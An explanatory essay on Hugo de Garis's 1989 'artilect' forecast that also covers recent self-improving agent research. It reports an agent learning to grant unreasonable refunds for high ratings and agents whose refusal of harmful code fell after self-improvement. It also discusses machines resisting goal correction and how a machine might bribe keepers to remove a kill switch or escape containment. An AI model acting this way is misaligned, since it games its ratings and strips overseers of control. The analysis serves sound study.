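# Hugo de Garis's 1989 essay on the twenty-first century artilect

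## The essay, its author and the ideas it started from

*The 21st. Century Artilect*, by Hugo de Garis (1990), is an essay about what happens to human politics once people know how to build machines far more intelligent than themselves. De Garis, an Australian researcher in artificial intelligence (AI), wrote it in May 1989. The philosophy journal *Revue Internationale de Philosophie* published it the following year, on pages 131 to 138, with the subtitle "Moral Dilemmas Concerning the Ultra Intelligent Machine". "Artilect" is his contraction of "artificial intellect".

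De Garis argues that within one to two human generations, engineers will build brain-like computers from millions or even billions of artificial neurons. Brain scientists will experiment on these machines to learn how the human brain functions, and their findings will help engineers build better ones. Eventually the machines will be able to redesign themselves, and people will have no way of knowing how the new versions will regard them. The main question in world politics will then be whether humans or artilects should be the dominant species on Earth. De Garis expects people to divide into Cosmists, who want to build artilects and leave them free to evolve, and Terras, who want to prevent them from being built. He expects the two groups to fight a bitter military conflict on a planetary scale. In one passage he puts the time frame at "20 to 50 years from now", which from 1989 means 2009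 to 2039.

De Garis was an AI researcher who worried about his own field. AI researchers in the late 1980s reminded him of the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, very few of whom, he thought, had considered what splitting the uranium atom would mean for humanity. Some had, including Leo Szilard, who tried in 1939 to persuade colleagues to keep their results secret. De Garis wanted AI researchers to start thinking about the consequences of their work sooner, and he called for a new branch of applied moral philosophy to help them.

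### Two articles, and two texts of one of them

De Garis made the same forecast to AI researchers at almost the same time in *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), published that June. It was the first article in AI Magazine's *Vol. 10 No. 2* (1989), ahead of several on expert systems, the rule-based programs that then dominated applied AI.

In the abstract of this companion article, de Garis makes two separate predictions: computers will have as many artificial neurons as the human brain within one generation, and researchers will have learned to use that capacity "in brainlike ways" within two. The hardware prediction could easily come true without the other. It is also bolder than the one in the essay, whose abstract predicts "millions if not billions" of neurons within one to two generations, while the main text credits the human brain with a trillion. (Modern counts put it nearer 86 billion.)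 The companion article ends by requesting a world conference on what de Garis calls the "artilect debate".

The essay survives in two slightly different versions, one published in the journal and one that de Garis posted on his own web page. The journal version has an extra opening paragraph in which he tells his philosophical readers that he will not discuss the relation of mind to brain, free will, or whether artificial intelligence is possible. He cites the best-known sceptics of the time, including John Searle, who held that running a program is not enough for understanding, and Hubert Dreyfus, who held that human skill does not reduce to rules. He then assumes that AI is a reasonable endeavour and asks what follows if it succeeds.

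De Garis missed very little by skipping Searle's argument, which concerns whether a machine understands anything. A machine that understood nothing could still outdo people and endanger them. Skipping Dreyfus's argument is more of a problem, because if Dreyfus was right about skill, artilects might not arrive on schedule or at all. But Dreyfus's main target was AI built from explicit rules, and de Garis was betting on a different kind.

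The web copy starts directly with that bet, and its reference list omits Searle, Dreyfus and the three other authors cited in the journal's extra paragraph. It reads like an earlier draft. In it, de Garis cites a paper by the AI researcher David Waltz as a 1987 company report, where the journal version has the 1988 book chapter, and he compares his factions to the capitalists and communists "of today", where the journal has "of the 20th Century". He probably added the paragraph for the philosophers and later posted the older file.

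The journal may have suited the essay better than its title suggests. *Theoretical foundations for artificial-intelligence and philosophy of the mind* (1990) is catalogued on pages 104 to 107 of issue 172, which also carried papers on robots that learn and on the place of AI in the study of cognition. The essay's pages, 131 to 138, would fit slightly later in the same issue.

### De Garis in 1989

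The web copy carries a Kyoto address and the title of head of the Brain Builder Group at ATR, a Japanese telecommunications research institute, but both are later than the text. According to de Garis (2001) in *The Artilect War*, a book manuscript with an autobiographical chapter, he was born in Sydney in 1947, took degrees in applied mathematics and theoretical physics, and worked with computers in industry in Brussels until he left out of boredom. At 40 he decided to return to university for a doctorate in AI at the University of Brussels (ULB). He left for Japan early in 1992 and moved to the Kyoto laboratory in 1993. A seminar biography from the Krasnow Institute at George Mason University dates the doctorate to 1991, while other biographies date it to 1992. De Garis was almost certainly a doctoral student in Brussels in his early forties when he wrote the essay, though this is inferred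 from these dates rather than from an affiliation printed in 1989.

His experiments were tiny. The networks in his doctoral work had at most 16 neurons, each connected to itself and to all the others, which makes 256 connections. De Garis wrote the strength of each connection as 8 binary digits, so that a string of 2,048 zeros and ones described a whole network. He then applied a genetic algorithm, a procedure that imitates natural selection. It works roughly like this:

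- Generate 100 random strings and build the network that each one describes.
- Let each network control a pair of simulated stick legs, and measure how far they walk.
- Discard the strings behind the poor walkers, copy the others with small random changes, and repeat for hundreds of generations.

After some tinkering, the legs walked. *An artificial brain*, by de Garis and Korkin (2001), describes this as the first moving behaviour that anyone had evolved in a neural network.

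De Garis based the forecast on the pace of progress in microelectronics. He cannot have extrapolated it from his own results, because sixteen neurons are too far from a billion. His work on the stick legs does help to explain why the essay's artilect tries out changes on itself and keeps the ones that succeed. This is very close to his laboratory method, except that the machine takes the place of the experimenter. He dates the start of this work to about 1989, so the method and the essay date from the same period. The ULB repository lists "Brain building" and "Darwin machines" among the keywords of a paper by De Garis (1991).

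De Garis was also an experienced campaigner. During the 1980s he promoted "masculism", a men's movement whose vocabulary he invented, and by his count he appeared in the media more than 150 times. He later wrote that this taught him he could push a new ideology to the media. Given this history, the terms he coined for the essay (artilect, intelligist, Cosmist, Terra) are less surprising.

The artificial-brain project for which de Garis became known began in Kyoto in 1993 and aimed to build a billion artificial neurons by 2001. His public warnings about such machines began roughly four years earlier, though some accounts date them to the project. The forecast therefore did not start as publicity for a machine he was already building.

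### Why connectionism raised hopes

The essay's technical optimism rests on connectionism, the approach to AI that builds networks out of simple neuron-like units. De Garis and Korkin give a plain description of one unit. It receives signals from its neighbours, multiplies each signal $S_i$ by a weight $W_i$, and adds up the results. If the total exceeds a threshold $T$, that is, if

$$S_1W_1 + S_2W_2 + \dots + S_nW_n > T,$$

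the unit "fires" and sends a signal on to others. What a network does depends on its wiring and its weights. A programmer therefore need not write down rules for recognising a face or moving a leg, provided that some automatic procedure can find weights that do the job.

For much of the 1970s few researchers had believed in such procedures. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved in *Perceptrons* (1969) that the simplest networks, with a single layer of adjustable weights, cannot compute some elementary functions. Opinion changed in 1986 with *Parallel Distributed Processing*, two volumes edited by David Rumelhart and James McClelland, which popularised a way of training networks with several layers. De Garis cites these volumes together with Teuvo Kohonen's work on networks that organise themselves and Carver Mead's on chips whose circuits imitate nerve cells. Someone reading all of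 this in 1989 could well have thought that the learning method and the hardware were becoming available together. The philosopher Margaret Boden (2017) traces today's deep learning to multilayer networks first theorised in the 1980s, which greater computing power and storage later made practical.

De Garis concluded that engineers would soon build "true" electronic brains, which is more than his references support. Even with more neurons, engineers would still need to know how to connect them. Other forecasters had faced the same problem. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Hans Moravec (1978), then at Stanford's AI laboratory, calculated that a typical computer was a million times less powerful than a human brain and that falling prices would close the gap around the end of the century. He admitted that people disagreed about when the right programs would follow, but he estimated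 a date by analogy with evolution, which had taken roughly equal steps from the first neurons to worms, to simple vertebrates and to humans. Technology had gone from electronic switching (1920) to computers (1950) to "semi-intelligent" machines (1980) in equal steps of 30 years, so he expected truly smart machines by 2010.

De Garis replaces Moravec's analogy with a mechanism. Neurophysiologists can do very little to a living brain, but they could run whatever experiments they liked on an artificial one, and each discovery would improve the next design. This is a better argument than Moravec's, but it is partly circular. Scientists can learn about the human brain from an artificial one only to the extent that the two already work in the same way, and how the human brain works is what they are trying to find out. They might still start with a crude resemblance and improve it over successive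 designs, but de Garis gives no reason to think that this would happen within a generation.

De Garis shows little of the professional support he claims. He writes that "a growing number" of intelligists, his word for AI researchers, take the artilect seriously, but he cites only a 1974 book by Donald Michie, the paper by Waltz, and his own companion article.

### Artilects and ultraintelligent machines

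The essay's subtitle borrows the term "ultraintelligent machine" from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who defined it in 1965 as a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. De Garis lists the term among his keywords, but Good does not appear in his references. In the abstract of the companion article, de Garis treats "artilect" and "ultraintelligent machine" as synonyms.

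De Garis's definition differs slightly from Good's. Good's concerns only ability, so a machine could meet it while doing exactly as its owners wished. De Garis first defines an artilect as any machine that can "think", but then narrows the word. Machines that obey human commands with docility, he writes, "are not artilects according to my conception of the word". He means a machine intelligent enough to modify itself and therefore beyond human control. Part of what looks like a prediction about artilects is thus true by definition, and the open question is whether anyone will build one.

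Other people used "artilect" more casually. The World Wide Words entry *Artilect* says that de Garis "apparently" coined the term and that it had come to cover devices that learn on their own, which the entry mentions alongside Sony's toy dog Aibo.

### What others had already written

Most of the essay's ideas were old by 1989. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline posted on the forum LessWrong in 2012, collects many of the relevant passages. The English writer Samuel Butler argued in 1863 that people were creating their own successors and would in time become "the inferior race". He proposed destroying every machine. Good wrote in 1959 that a good enough machine could design an even better one, setting off an "explosion" that would lead either to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

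The idea of an arms race was also already in print. In 1966 Cade expected governments to realise that a state led by a superhuman machine would dominate the others, and that the machine would be fully useful only if nobody restricted what it knew. Each major nation would then have to hand control to "mechanical ministers" or submit to a rival that had done so. In 1988 Moravec argued for building intelligent machines even though he agreed that they threaten human existence. He thought a culture that does not become more competent will sooner or later fall to a virus, an asteroid or some other disaster. De Garis's call for a world conference had a precedent too. In 1970 Good proposed an association to consider the ultraintelligent machine, and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980.

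None of these passages describes mass politics. Butler wanted machines destroyed and Moravec wanted them built, but each spoke only for himself. Cade's rivals are states, and all of them want the machine. Good came closest in 1970, when he imagined an ultraintelligent machine having "neo-Luddites" ridiculed at first and later, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. But in his story the machine already exists and suppresses its opponents, while de Garis imagines two human movements, as large as capitalism and communism, fighting over whether to build it.

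Butler had already imagined a war over machines, too. In his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), the inhabitants of a remote country have long since abolished their advanced machinery, after a civil war between "machinists" and "anti-machinists" that killed half the population. De Garis moved the war from satire to a forecast about the real world, with dates, and gave the builders a different motive. Cade's governments build out of fear of one another, and Moravec's culture builds in order to survive. De Garis's Cosmists argue that humanity has a moral duty to begin the next phase of evolution, and that refusing would be a "crime" on a cosmic scale.

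## How the essay expects machines to escape human control

In his technical argument, de Garis expects large artificial brains to lead to machines that redesign themselves and may stop caring about people. The hardware arrived roughly when he expected, but the neuroscience did not, and AI advanced without it.

### Brain-like computers and the dates

De Garis dates the forecast in two ways. One is "one to two human generations" from 1989, which falls between 2014 and 2049 at 25 to 30 years per generation. The other is 2009 to 2039, which has about thirteen years left, and he gives it for the political decision on whether to allow artilects rather than for any particular machine.

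The machines closest to those he described are neuromorphic computers, whose chips imitate neurons that send one another brief pulses. Intel has built one called Hala Point, with 1.15 billion artificial neurons, and compares its capacity to an owl's brain. Pereira (2025), in *China Builds World’s Largest Neuromorphic Supercomputer*, describes a Chinese machine, Darwin Monkey, which simulates billions of neurons on about as much power as a household uses. The Dresden company SpiNNcloud has planned a larger machine, which would have up to 5 billion neurons at half size and 10 billion when complete, according to eeNews Europe's *World’s largest neuromorphic supercomputer aims at 10bn neurons*.

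By a modern count, the human brain has 86 billion neurons. Hala Point has a little over 1 percent of that number, and the complete Dresden machine would have about 12 percent. The essay's hardware prediction therefore came true, but the bolder prediction in the companion article did not.

His mistake about the brain itself hardly matters. A trillion neurons is about twelve times too many, but if hardware doubles every two years, a factor of twelve takes only seven years to make up. (By 2001 he was using a figure of ten billion, which is nearly nine times too few.) His comparison of speeds also holds up. He has neurons signalling at hundreds of metres per second and electronics at close to the speed of light, "a million times faster". The fastest human nerve fibres manage roughly 100 metres per second, and

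$$\frac{3\times10^8\ \text{m/s}}{100\ \text{m/s}} = 3\times10^6,$$

so he was, if anything, cautious. But this is a ratio between signals, not between thoughts. How fast a machine thinks also depends on how many steps a thought takes and how long the machine spends fetching data for each one.

De Garis's claim that genes give the human brain a "fixed architecture" is weaker. Brains rewire themselves whenever people learn, and a genome of three billion letters could not list a quadrillion connections one by one. But the rest of his argument depends only on the fact that a computer's owner can double its size or run a copy with one part changed, which people cannot do with their own brains.

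### Design without neuroscience

SpiNNcloud has since renamed itself Sparxity. Peddie (2026), in *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich*, reports that its new system at a German supercomputing centre has 656,640 processing cores, and that the company is expanding from neuromorphic computing into AI inference, which means running already-trained models. The company is now seeking a market for brain-like hardware in an industry that developed without it.

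De Garis expected brain science to supply the designs for intelligent machines. The developers of today's language models instead choose a general network design, start with random weights, and train the network on enormous amounts of text. After each prediction of the next word, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Further training then rewards useful answers. The neuron-like unit came from brain science decades before the essay, but nobody had to find out how a brain stores a memory to build these systems.

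De Garis did not wait for neuroscience either when he tried to build a brain himself. By about 2000, he and Korkin had cut the plan from a billion neurons to 75 million, divided among 64,000 small networks. Their special-purpose computer, the CAM-Brain Machine, could evolve one network in about a second, using the same kind of genetic algorithm that had made the stick legs walk. A team of human "brain architects" would decide what each network was for, how to score it, and how to connect it to the others. De Garis and Korkin allowed half an hour of thought per network, or 32,000 hours in total.

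The finished brain would control a robot kitten. De Garis had promised the kitten in 1997, and it was still "about 2 years" away when he and Korkin wrote. *Hugo de Garis*, a profile from his time at the Brussels laboratory Starlab, mentions serious funding problems and a deeper limitation. The machine could evolve a network only if someone specified exactly what output it should give for each input, and nobody can do that for a skill such as dealing with other people. Training on text avoids this problem because the next word always serves as the target output. Starlab went bankrupt in 2001, and the brain was apparently never used to control a kitten.

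By then de Garis had become gloomier about timing. "We still haven't a clue how the brain works," he told the profile's author. In the 2001 draft of his book, he guessed that researchers would need at least 50 years to begin making real achievements in artificial brains, a guess that made sense if neuroscience had to come first. That is well past the end of his 1989 window.

### Redesign by trial and selection

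De Garis expects artilects to run "Darwinian experiments" on themselves, or on parts of themselves, and keep the successful results. They might also discover new principles of "intelligence theory" and use them to rebuild themselves. Because smarter machines are better designers, as Good had already argued, progress could accelerate until artilects surpass people as much as people surpass mice.

A machine could change itself by random trial without understanding its own design, but this is slow, and most random changes do harm. Redesign from theory could be fast, but a machine that understands its design has no need to change itself at random. De Garis uses theory to explain the take-off and randomness to explain the loss of control, but he does not say how one machine would combine the two methods.

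Recent experiments suggest how a machine might improve itself. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a program that rewrites its own code to become a better programmer. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are not feasible in practice, so the newer system tests each change instead. It starts with an archive containing one agent, a language model with a little code that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from the archive, favouring those that score well and have produced few new versions. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its own code. The new version then attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if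 its score has dropped.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software, up from 20.0 percent at the start. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. When the original agent made all the changes, the gains soon tapered off. Keeping only the latest version also hurt results, and the best agent's own ancestry included two dips in performance. The changes were far from random, since a language model had reasoned about each one. But neither the model nor anyone else could tell beforehand which would work, so a machine can redesign itself fairly intelligently without knowing what effect its changes will have.

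De Garis worried that the offspring of a failed experiment might refuse to let their parents "terminate" them. That left him with three options: fewer experiments, replacement of old artilects by new ones, or mass migration into space in search of resources. The archive also offers a way around this problem, because stored software takes up a little disk space and does not need to run. But this only helps while someone else decides which copies run.

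All of these changes were made to the code around a language model, while the model stayed the same. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes several later designs, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by the branch of descendants it starts. In the 2025 system, a fixed, hand-written procedure produced the instructions for each self-improvement. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made a more basic change by including that procedure in the code that the agent can rewrite. The agents then began to add performance records and notes for later versions.

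The researchers developed these agents on two tasks, predicting which papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for a simulated robot, and then moved them to a third, grading answers to olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 rounds, the transferred agents had produced graders that scored 0.630, while the original agent's median result was still zero. Transferring only the part that makes improvements gave 0.620, so nearly all of the benefit came from that part. Some of the gap is trivial, because the starting agent scored zero by answering in the wrong format. In a longer run, the score was 0.640 with the head start and 0.610 without it, a difference that is not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues write in *Hyperagents* that they have not yet established self-accelerating improvement. The experiments show that de Garis's mechanism exists, but they do not show the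 take-off he expected.

### Who judges the judge?

The essay considers a machine that changes the part of itself that evaluates changes. Any machine is finite, so a chain of parts that evaluate other parts has to end somewhere. De Garis calls the parts at the end "givens". They determine how the machine works, and no higher part evaluates them.

Suppose a machine rates every proposed change by some standard $G$, and then considers replacing $G$ with $G'$. "What is meant by quality in such a context?" de Garis asks. If the machine decides by $G$, it is still relying on the old standard, but if it decides by $G'$, its reasoning is circular. It could add a higher standard to choose between the two, but it would then have to take that standard as given.

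Researchers now face this as an engineering problem. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues note that adding another level on top only moves the problem up a level, without end. They let the agent rewrite its own improvement procedure but not the tests, which people supplied. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) uses the term "evaluator drift" for changes in the criteria used to judge updates. If developers revise an evaluator using outputs it selected earlier, its blind spots may get worse with each round.

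De Garis looks to biology for an answer. Nobody judged whether sex or mutation was a good innovation, but the lineages that had them survived. He thinks survivability may be the only standard available to artilects too. This works better as a prediction about which machines will exist than as a standard that a machine would choose. Without any other form of selection, only the variants that persist will remain. In the experiments above, however, test scores that people chose determined which variants were kept. De Garis himself doubts the standard, because survival means little to an artilect that need never die.

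Changes at this level could reach the artilects' "moral circuits". The artilects might then lose their sympathy for people and decide, during a shortage of materials, to remove the "hungriest" of the inferior species. De Garis argues that this is possible, though not that it is likely, because attitudes are physical states that can change, and people would be in no position to check for such changes.

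A capable machine would probably resist such a change, however. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a machine judges the future by its current goals, so it would rate a future in which it pursues different goals as bad. His example is a book-loving agent that an arsonist wants to alter so that it enjoys burning books. In terms of the puzzle, the machine uses $G$ to evaluate $G'$ and rejects it. By this objection, a machine that began with sympathy for people would keep it, but there is a different danger, because a machine that began with a slightly wrong goal would also keep that goal and resist correction.

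A machine may also want to keep its goals but be unable to, because it would have to predict the behaviour of a successor that is supposed to be smarter. De Garis argues that people cannot understand changes to an artilect's brain because this "requires a greater intellect than we possess". The same argument applies to an artilect trying to understand its successor. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites conditional results on goal preservation for idealised agents, and work on how an agent might justify trusting a successor that it cannot fully simulate. It is still an open question whether systems built on language models can keep their goals through long series of updates. An artilect that took its goals seriously might therefore refuse to redesign itself, and there would be no take-off. The drift De Garis describes requires a machine that is careless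 about its goals, overconfident about its successors, or under enough pressure to take the risk.

Today's agents can be careless. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how safely agents behave before and after they improve themselves at ordinary work. One agent completed three rounds of software repairs and wrote notes on what it had learned. It refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code beforehand but only 54.4 percent with the notes in view, although the underlying model had not changed. In another test, an automatic procedure rearranged an agent's working steps to raise its programming score, and refusals fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. The rearranged agent wrote several drafts and tended to pick the most detailed one, even if it was harmful. A simulated customer-service agent behaved well for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund,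 received a high rating for it, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. Simple fixes helped only partly. Telling the first agent to treat its notes only as reference raised its refusals to 66.9 percent.

The procedures in these experiments selected for success at the task, not for bad behaviour, and the agents became less cautious as a side effect. This is very close to what de Garis described, but he would not have expected the agents that stopped refusing to become more willing to do what people told them.

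Developers can also watch for drift from a system's original goals. *SAHOO* (2026) describes a method that measures this drift in a self-improving system and rejects capability gains that break set constraints. On three types of task, quality improved while alignment stayed stable. This is good evidence that developers can avoid drift when someone outside the loop sets the constraints, but weaker evidence about a machine that tries to fool the detector, which the paper leaves to future work.

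De Garis had little faith in values that people install at the start. He considered Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that stop robots from harming people, "inappropriate" for machines that change themselves at random. The habit of refusing harmful requests is also an installed value, and a set of notes on software repair weakened it in experiments by Shao and colleagues.

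### Machines that obey

De Garis accepts that engineers will build machines that show real intelligence and "remain totally obedient", but he does not count them as artilects. Readers who think people can make AI safe have some reason to object, because his definition ties self-modification to freedom from human control, and a machine can modify itself without escaping control. The Darwin Gödel Machine modifies itself inside an isolated computing environment, under time limits and human monitoring, and Zhang and colleagues found no sign of harmful behaviour. It is a weak system, and in *Hyperagents* the researchers expect such safeguards to come under strain as capabilities grow. They may well be right, but a definition cannot establish what very intelligent machines could do.

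De Garis later argued that machines could escape human control. The 2001 draft of *The Artilect War* includes objections from readers of his website along with his replies. One reader wants a bomb inside every machine. De Garis answers that this might work for an isolated machine, but that destroying a whole network could do people too much harm, just as losing the Internet would. A machine that knew about the bomb would also try to get rid of it, perhaps by offering its keepers a cure for cancer. He thinks withholding weapons fails for a similar reason, since a clever enough machine could bargain for access to them. People could cut the machine off from the world, "but then why build the artilect in the first place"?

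That last reply is his best because it does not depend on how anyone defines an artilect. The more useful a machine is, the more access it needs, and the harder it is to contain. But in his replies about bombs and weapons, de Garis assumes that the machine has goals its owners do not share, and in the first case he says so ("assuming it had a survival instinct"). These replies are good reasons to think that a hostile machine would be hard to restrain, but they are not evidence that it would be hostile.

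Another reader proposed building "respect for humanity" into the machines' most basic software, so that later generations would inherit it. De Garis answers from laboratory experience that he evolves his circuits instead of designing them, so he cannot predict what they will do, and mutations would alter any rule he put in. His answer applies fairly well to today's networks, which developers train without understanding in detail how they work. He adds that artilects could undo the programming. Omohundro's argument counts against this second point, because a machine that really respected humanity would have no obvious reason to do so.

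One reader asked why people should not stop "just short of the artilect", and suggested destroying any machine that recognised itself in a mirror. De Garis replies that many Cosmists would call this murder, and that the reader underestimates the "religious pull to create godlike creatures". In this exchange he raises no technical objection to the idea that people could build useful machines and stop there, but he does not believe that all of them would agree to stop.

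## How the essay expects politics to divide

Once people know how to build artilects, de Garis expects one question to dominate politics: "Do we, or do we not, allow such artilects to be built?" He doubts that governments will answer it in time. He predicts that no world state will exist by 2039 with the power to enforce a ban, so military powers will argue that they cannot stop research in case the "other side" builds smarter "soldier robots". Research will then continue "until it is too late". If a ban does come, he expects people to divide into Cosmists and Terras over whether it should last forever.

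### Why armies would not stop

De Garis's reasoning about the military is the standard logic of an arms race. Suppose that each of two rival countries can either race or stop. Let $W$ be the result for a country that races alone, $S$ the result if both stop, $R$ the result if both race, and $L$ the result for a country that stops alone. In an ordinary arms race, each country ranks them

$$W > S > R > L.$$

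Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival holds back, racing yields $W$ instead of $S$, and if the rival races, it yields $R$ instead of $L$. Both countries therefore race and end up with $R$, although both would have preferred $S$. A world state could prevent this by punishing racing.

This ranking does not really fit artilects, which de Garis defines as beyond human control. The soldier robots that generals want are obedient, so they are not artilects by his definition. A country that builds an artilect alone gains no weapon and has the same problem as everyone else, so $W$ falls below $S$. A government that understood this and trusted its rival to stop would want to stop too. It would need a way to check on the rival, but not necessarily a world state.

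De Garis therefore has to explain how obedient soldier robots would lead to artilects. One explanation comes from Cade, who argued in 1966 that a machine is fully useful only if nobody restricts it, which gives rivals a reason to loosen their controls. Governments might also underestimate the danger.

American military policy in 2026 gives this some support. In a January memorandum on AI strategy, the US Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and tells commanders that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean that a system pursues the goals its developers intend. If the department means it that way, the statement is very close to what de Garis predicted. But the passage is about how quickly the department adopts AI, so the word may only mean agreement between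 offices. Other parts of the memorandum are clearer. The department wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and it lets a board that meets monthly waive any requirement not set by law. Pete Hegseth, the department's head, said that it now treats barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

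In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and robots across the armed forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he wants it established by 1 October 2027 and that Congress must first pass legislation. The department's announcement, reproduced in *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), presents the command as the fastest peacetime operational shift in modern military history. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the Pentagon has asked for $74 billion for drones and defences against them, as part of an attempt to triple its spending on autonomous warfare. Hegseth based his case on the war in Ukraine, which he thinks shows the need to adapt quickly. This is the kind of competition de Garis had in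 mind, although large numbers of affordable drones are a long way from machines that redesign themselves.

De Garis was less accurate in expecting military and political pressure to keep artilect research funded. In a conference paper from about 2008, he added economic momentum as a second force but ranked it below military momentum. So far, the economic force has been stronger. Private companies build the most capable models for paying customers, and the Department of War plans to take advantage of the "hundreds of billions" that investors are spending. A ban would therefore have to stop a large industry as well as the military, though a government can regulate companies on its own territory through ordinary law.

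The argument that a country must not slow down is now common in policy debates. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a debate in which one team argued that falling behind in technology is the most dangerous risk, and that the United States cannot wait for proper legislation. Even their opponents accepted that faster development is crucial. The two sides disagreed about whether rapid acceleration would make the country safer or lead to escalation.

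### A ban without a world government

De Garis thought the artilect question justified setting up a "skeleton world government" within a generation. He expected global telecommunications and a world language to help, and wrote that the idea "may not be as naive as it sounds". But he had just said that a world state able to enforce a ban was unlikely within 20 to 50 years. The two claims are consistent only if the skeleton government is much weaker than a world state, and then it could not enforce the ban.

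De Garis expected global communications and a common language to lead to a world government within a generation of 1989, which would mean by some point between 2014 and 2019. He was largely right about the conditions, since by then the Internet connected much of the world and English was the common language of science and business, but no world government had followed.

De Garis does not discuss treaties, which allow countries to ban something without a world government. Such treaties have a mixed record. Most countries have joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but it has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons program after signing it. A treaty on AI might be easier to verify as long as training the strongest models requires large data centers, which are harder to hide than biology laboratories.

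The Statement on Superintelligence is the closest thing to de Garis's ban. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published it in October 2025. Its signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people have signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon.

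Governments have proposed much less. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out plans for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese government said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, neither side put this in a written statement.

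All of these proposals assume that development will continue. De Garis has been right so far that there would be no enforceable ban, but the lack of a world state is only part of the reason. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has asked for a ban.

### Should a ban last forever?

De Garis then supposes that a ban, or at least a moratorium, exists and asks whether it should "remain in force forever". The Statement on Superintelligence sets the conditions for lifting a ban in advance, an answer he did not consider. But nobody could ever show that an artilect in his sense is controllable, so the signers' ban would be permanent for artilects, even though it would be temporary for a superintelligence that obeys.

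Cosmists would object to a permanent ban because they believe in a duty to start the next phase of evolution. The essay gives this belief little more than a rhetorical question, but de Garis develops it in the conference paper, where Cosmists compare "puny" human lives of 80 years with a universe billions of years old that contains a trillion trillion stars. They want artilects to explore and understand it, and the project gives them something like a religion. His other Cosmist arguments, that people cannot suppress their curiosity and that economic and military momentum will be too strong, are reasons to expect artilects but don't show why anyone should want them.

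The appeal to the size and age of the universe is weaker than it looks, because a delay of a few centuries hardly matters on that scale. A Cosmist could therefore accept a very long moratorium. The duty to build artilects also depends on whether their existence would be worth anything. If artilects had no experiences, it is hard to see why replacing people with them would be an advance, however much physics they knew. De Garis could set aside questions about machine minds when discussing danger, but he needs to answer them here. Even if artilects would be the next phase of evolution, it does not follow that people have a duty to build them, since evolution also produces harmful things such as parasites.

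The Terras have an easier case to make because they need to show only that nobody could rule out hostile artilects and that everyone's life is at stake. In the conference paper, they also complain that Cosmists would endanger people who want no part in the project. This is probably their best argument, since a sense of cosmic duty that might justify risking one's own life hardly justifies risking everyone else's.

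They go further, however, and want to resist the Cosmists "at any cost". De Garis later writes that they would rather kill a few million Cosmists than risk the survival of billions of people. Taking five million deaths and a world population of eight billion, and counting only people now alive, the killing would save lives on average if it removed a risk of extinction greater than

$$\frac{5\times10^6}{8\times10^9} \approx 0.06\%.$$

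Even people who thought extinction very unlikely could accept this reasoning, which helps explain why de Garis feared it. But the reasoning assumes that the killing would work and stop at five million. If the Cosmists fought back and a billion people died, the killing would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than 12.5 percentage points for the argument to hold.

### From a quarrel to a war

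The essay does not explain how the dispute turns into a conflict on a "planetary and military scale". De Garis only compares the two groups to capitalists and communists. In the conference paper, he gives the Terras a reason to attack first, because they will certainly lose if they wait until artilects exist. The Cosmists know this and arm themselves. Two frightened groups could plausibly go to war this way, but each would need an army.

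Capitalists and communists had armies because each side governed powerful states. De Garis's argument about the military puts the major armies on the side of the builders, and in the conference paper he expects Cosmism to be "an entrenched philosophy" in defence departments. That leaves the Terras with supporters but few soldiers. He solves this there by having them seize a world government in a coup. In 1989 he had proposed a world government, which still does not exist, as a way to handle the artilect problem, but in the conference paper the Terras use it to start the war.

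De Garis suggests a way out. Twenty-first-century space technology might make it possible to move whole populations of Cosmist scientists and technicians to "some distant planet", where they could build artilects and "suffer the consequences". He thinks some Terra politicians would still refuse, because the artilects might come back and easily defeat any defences.

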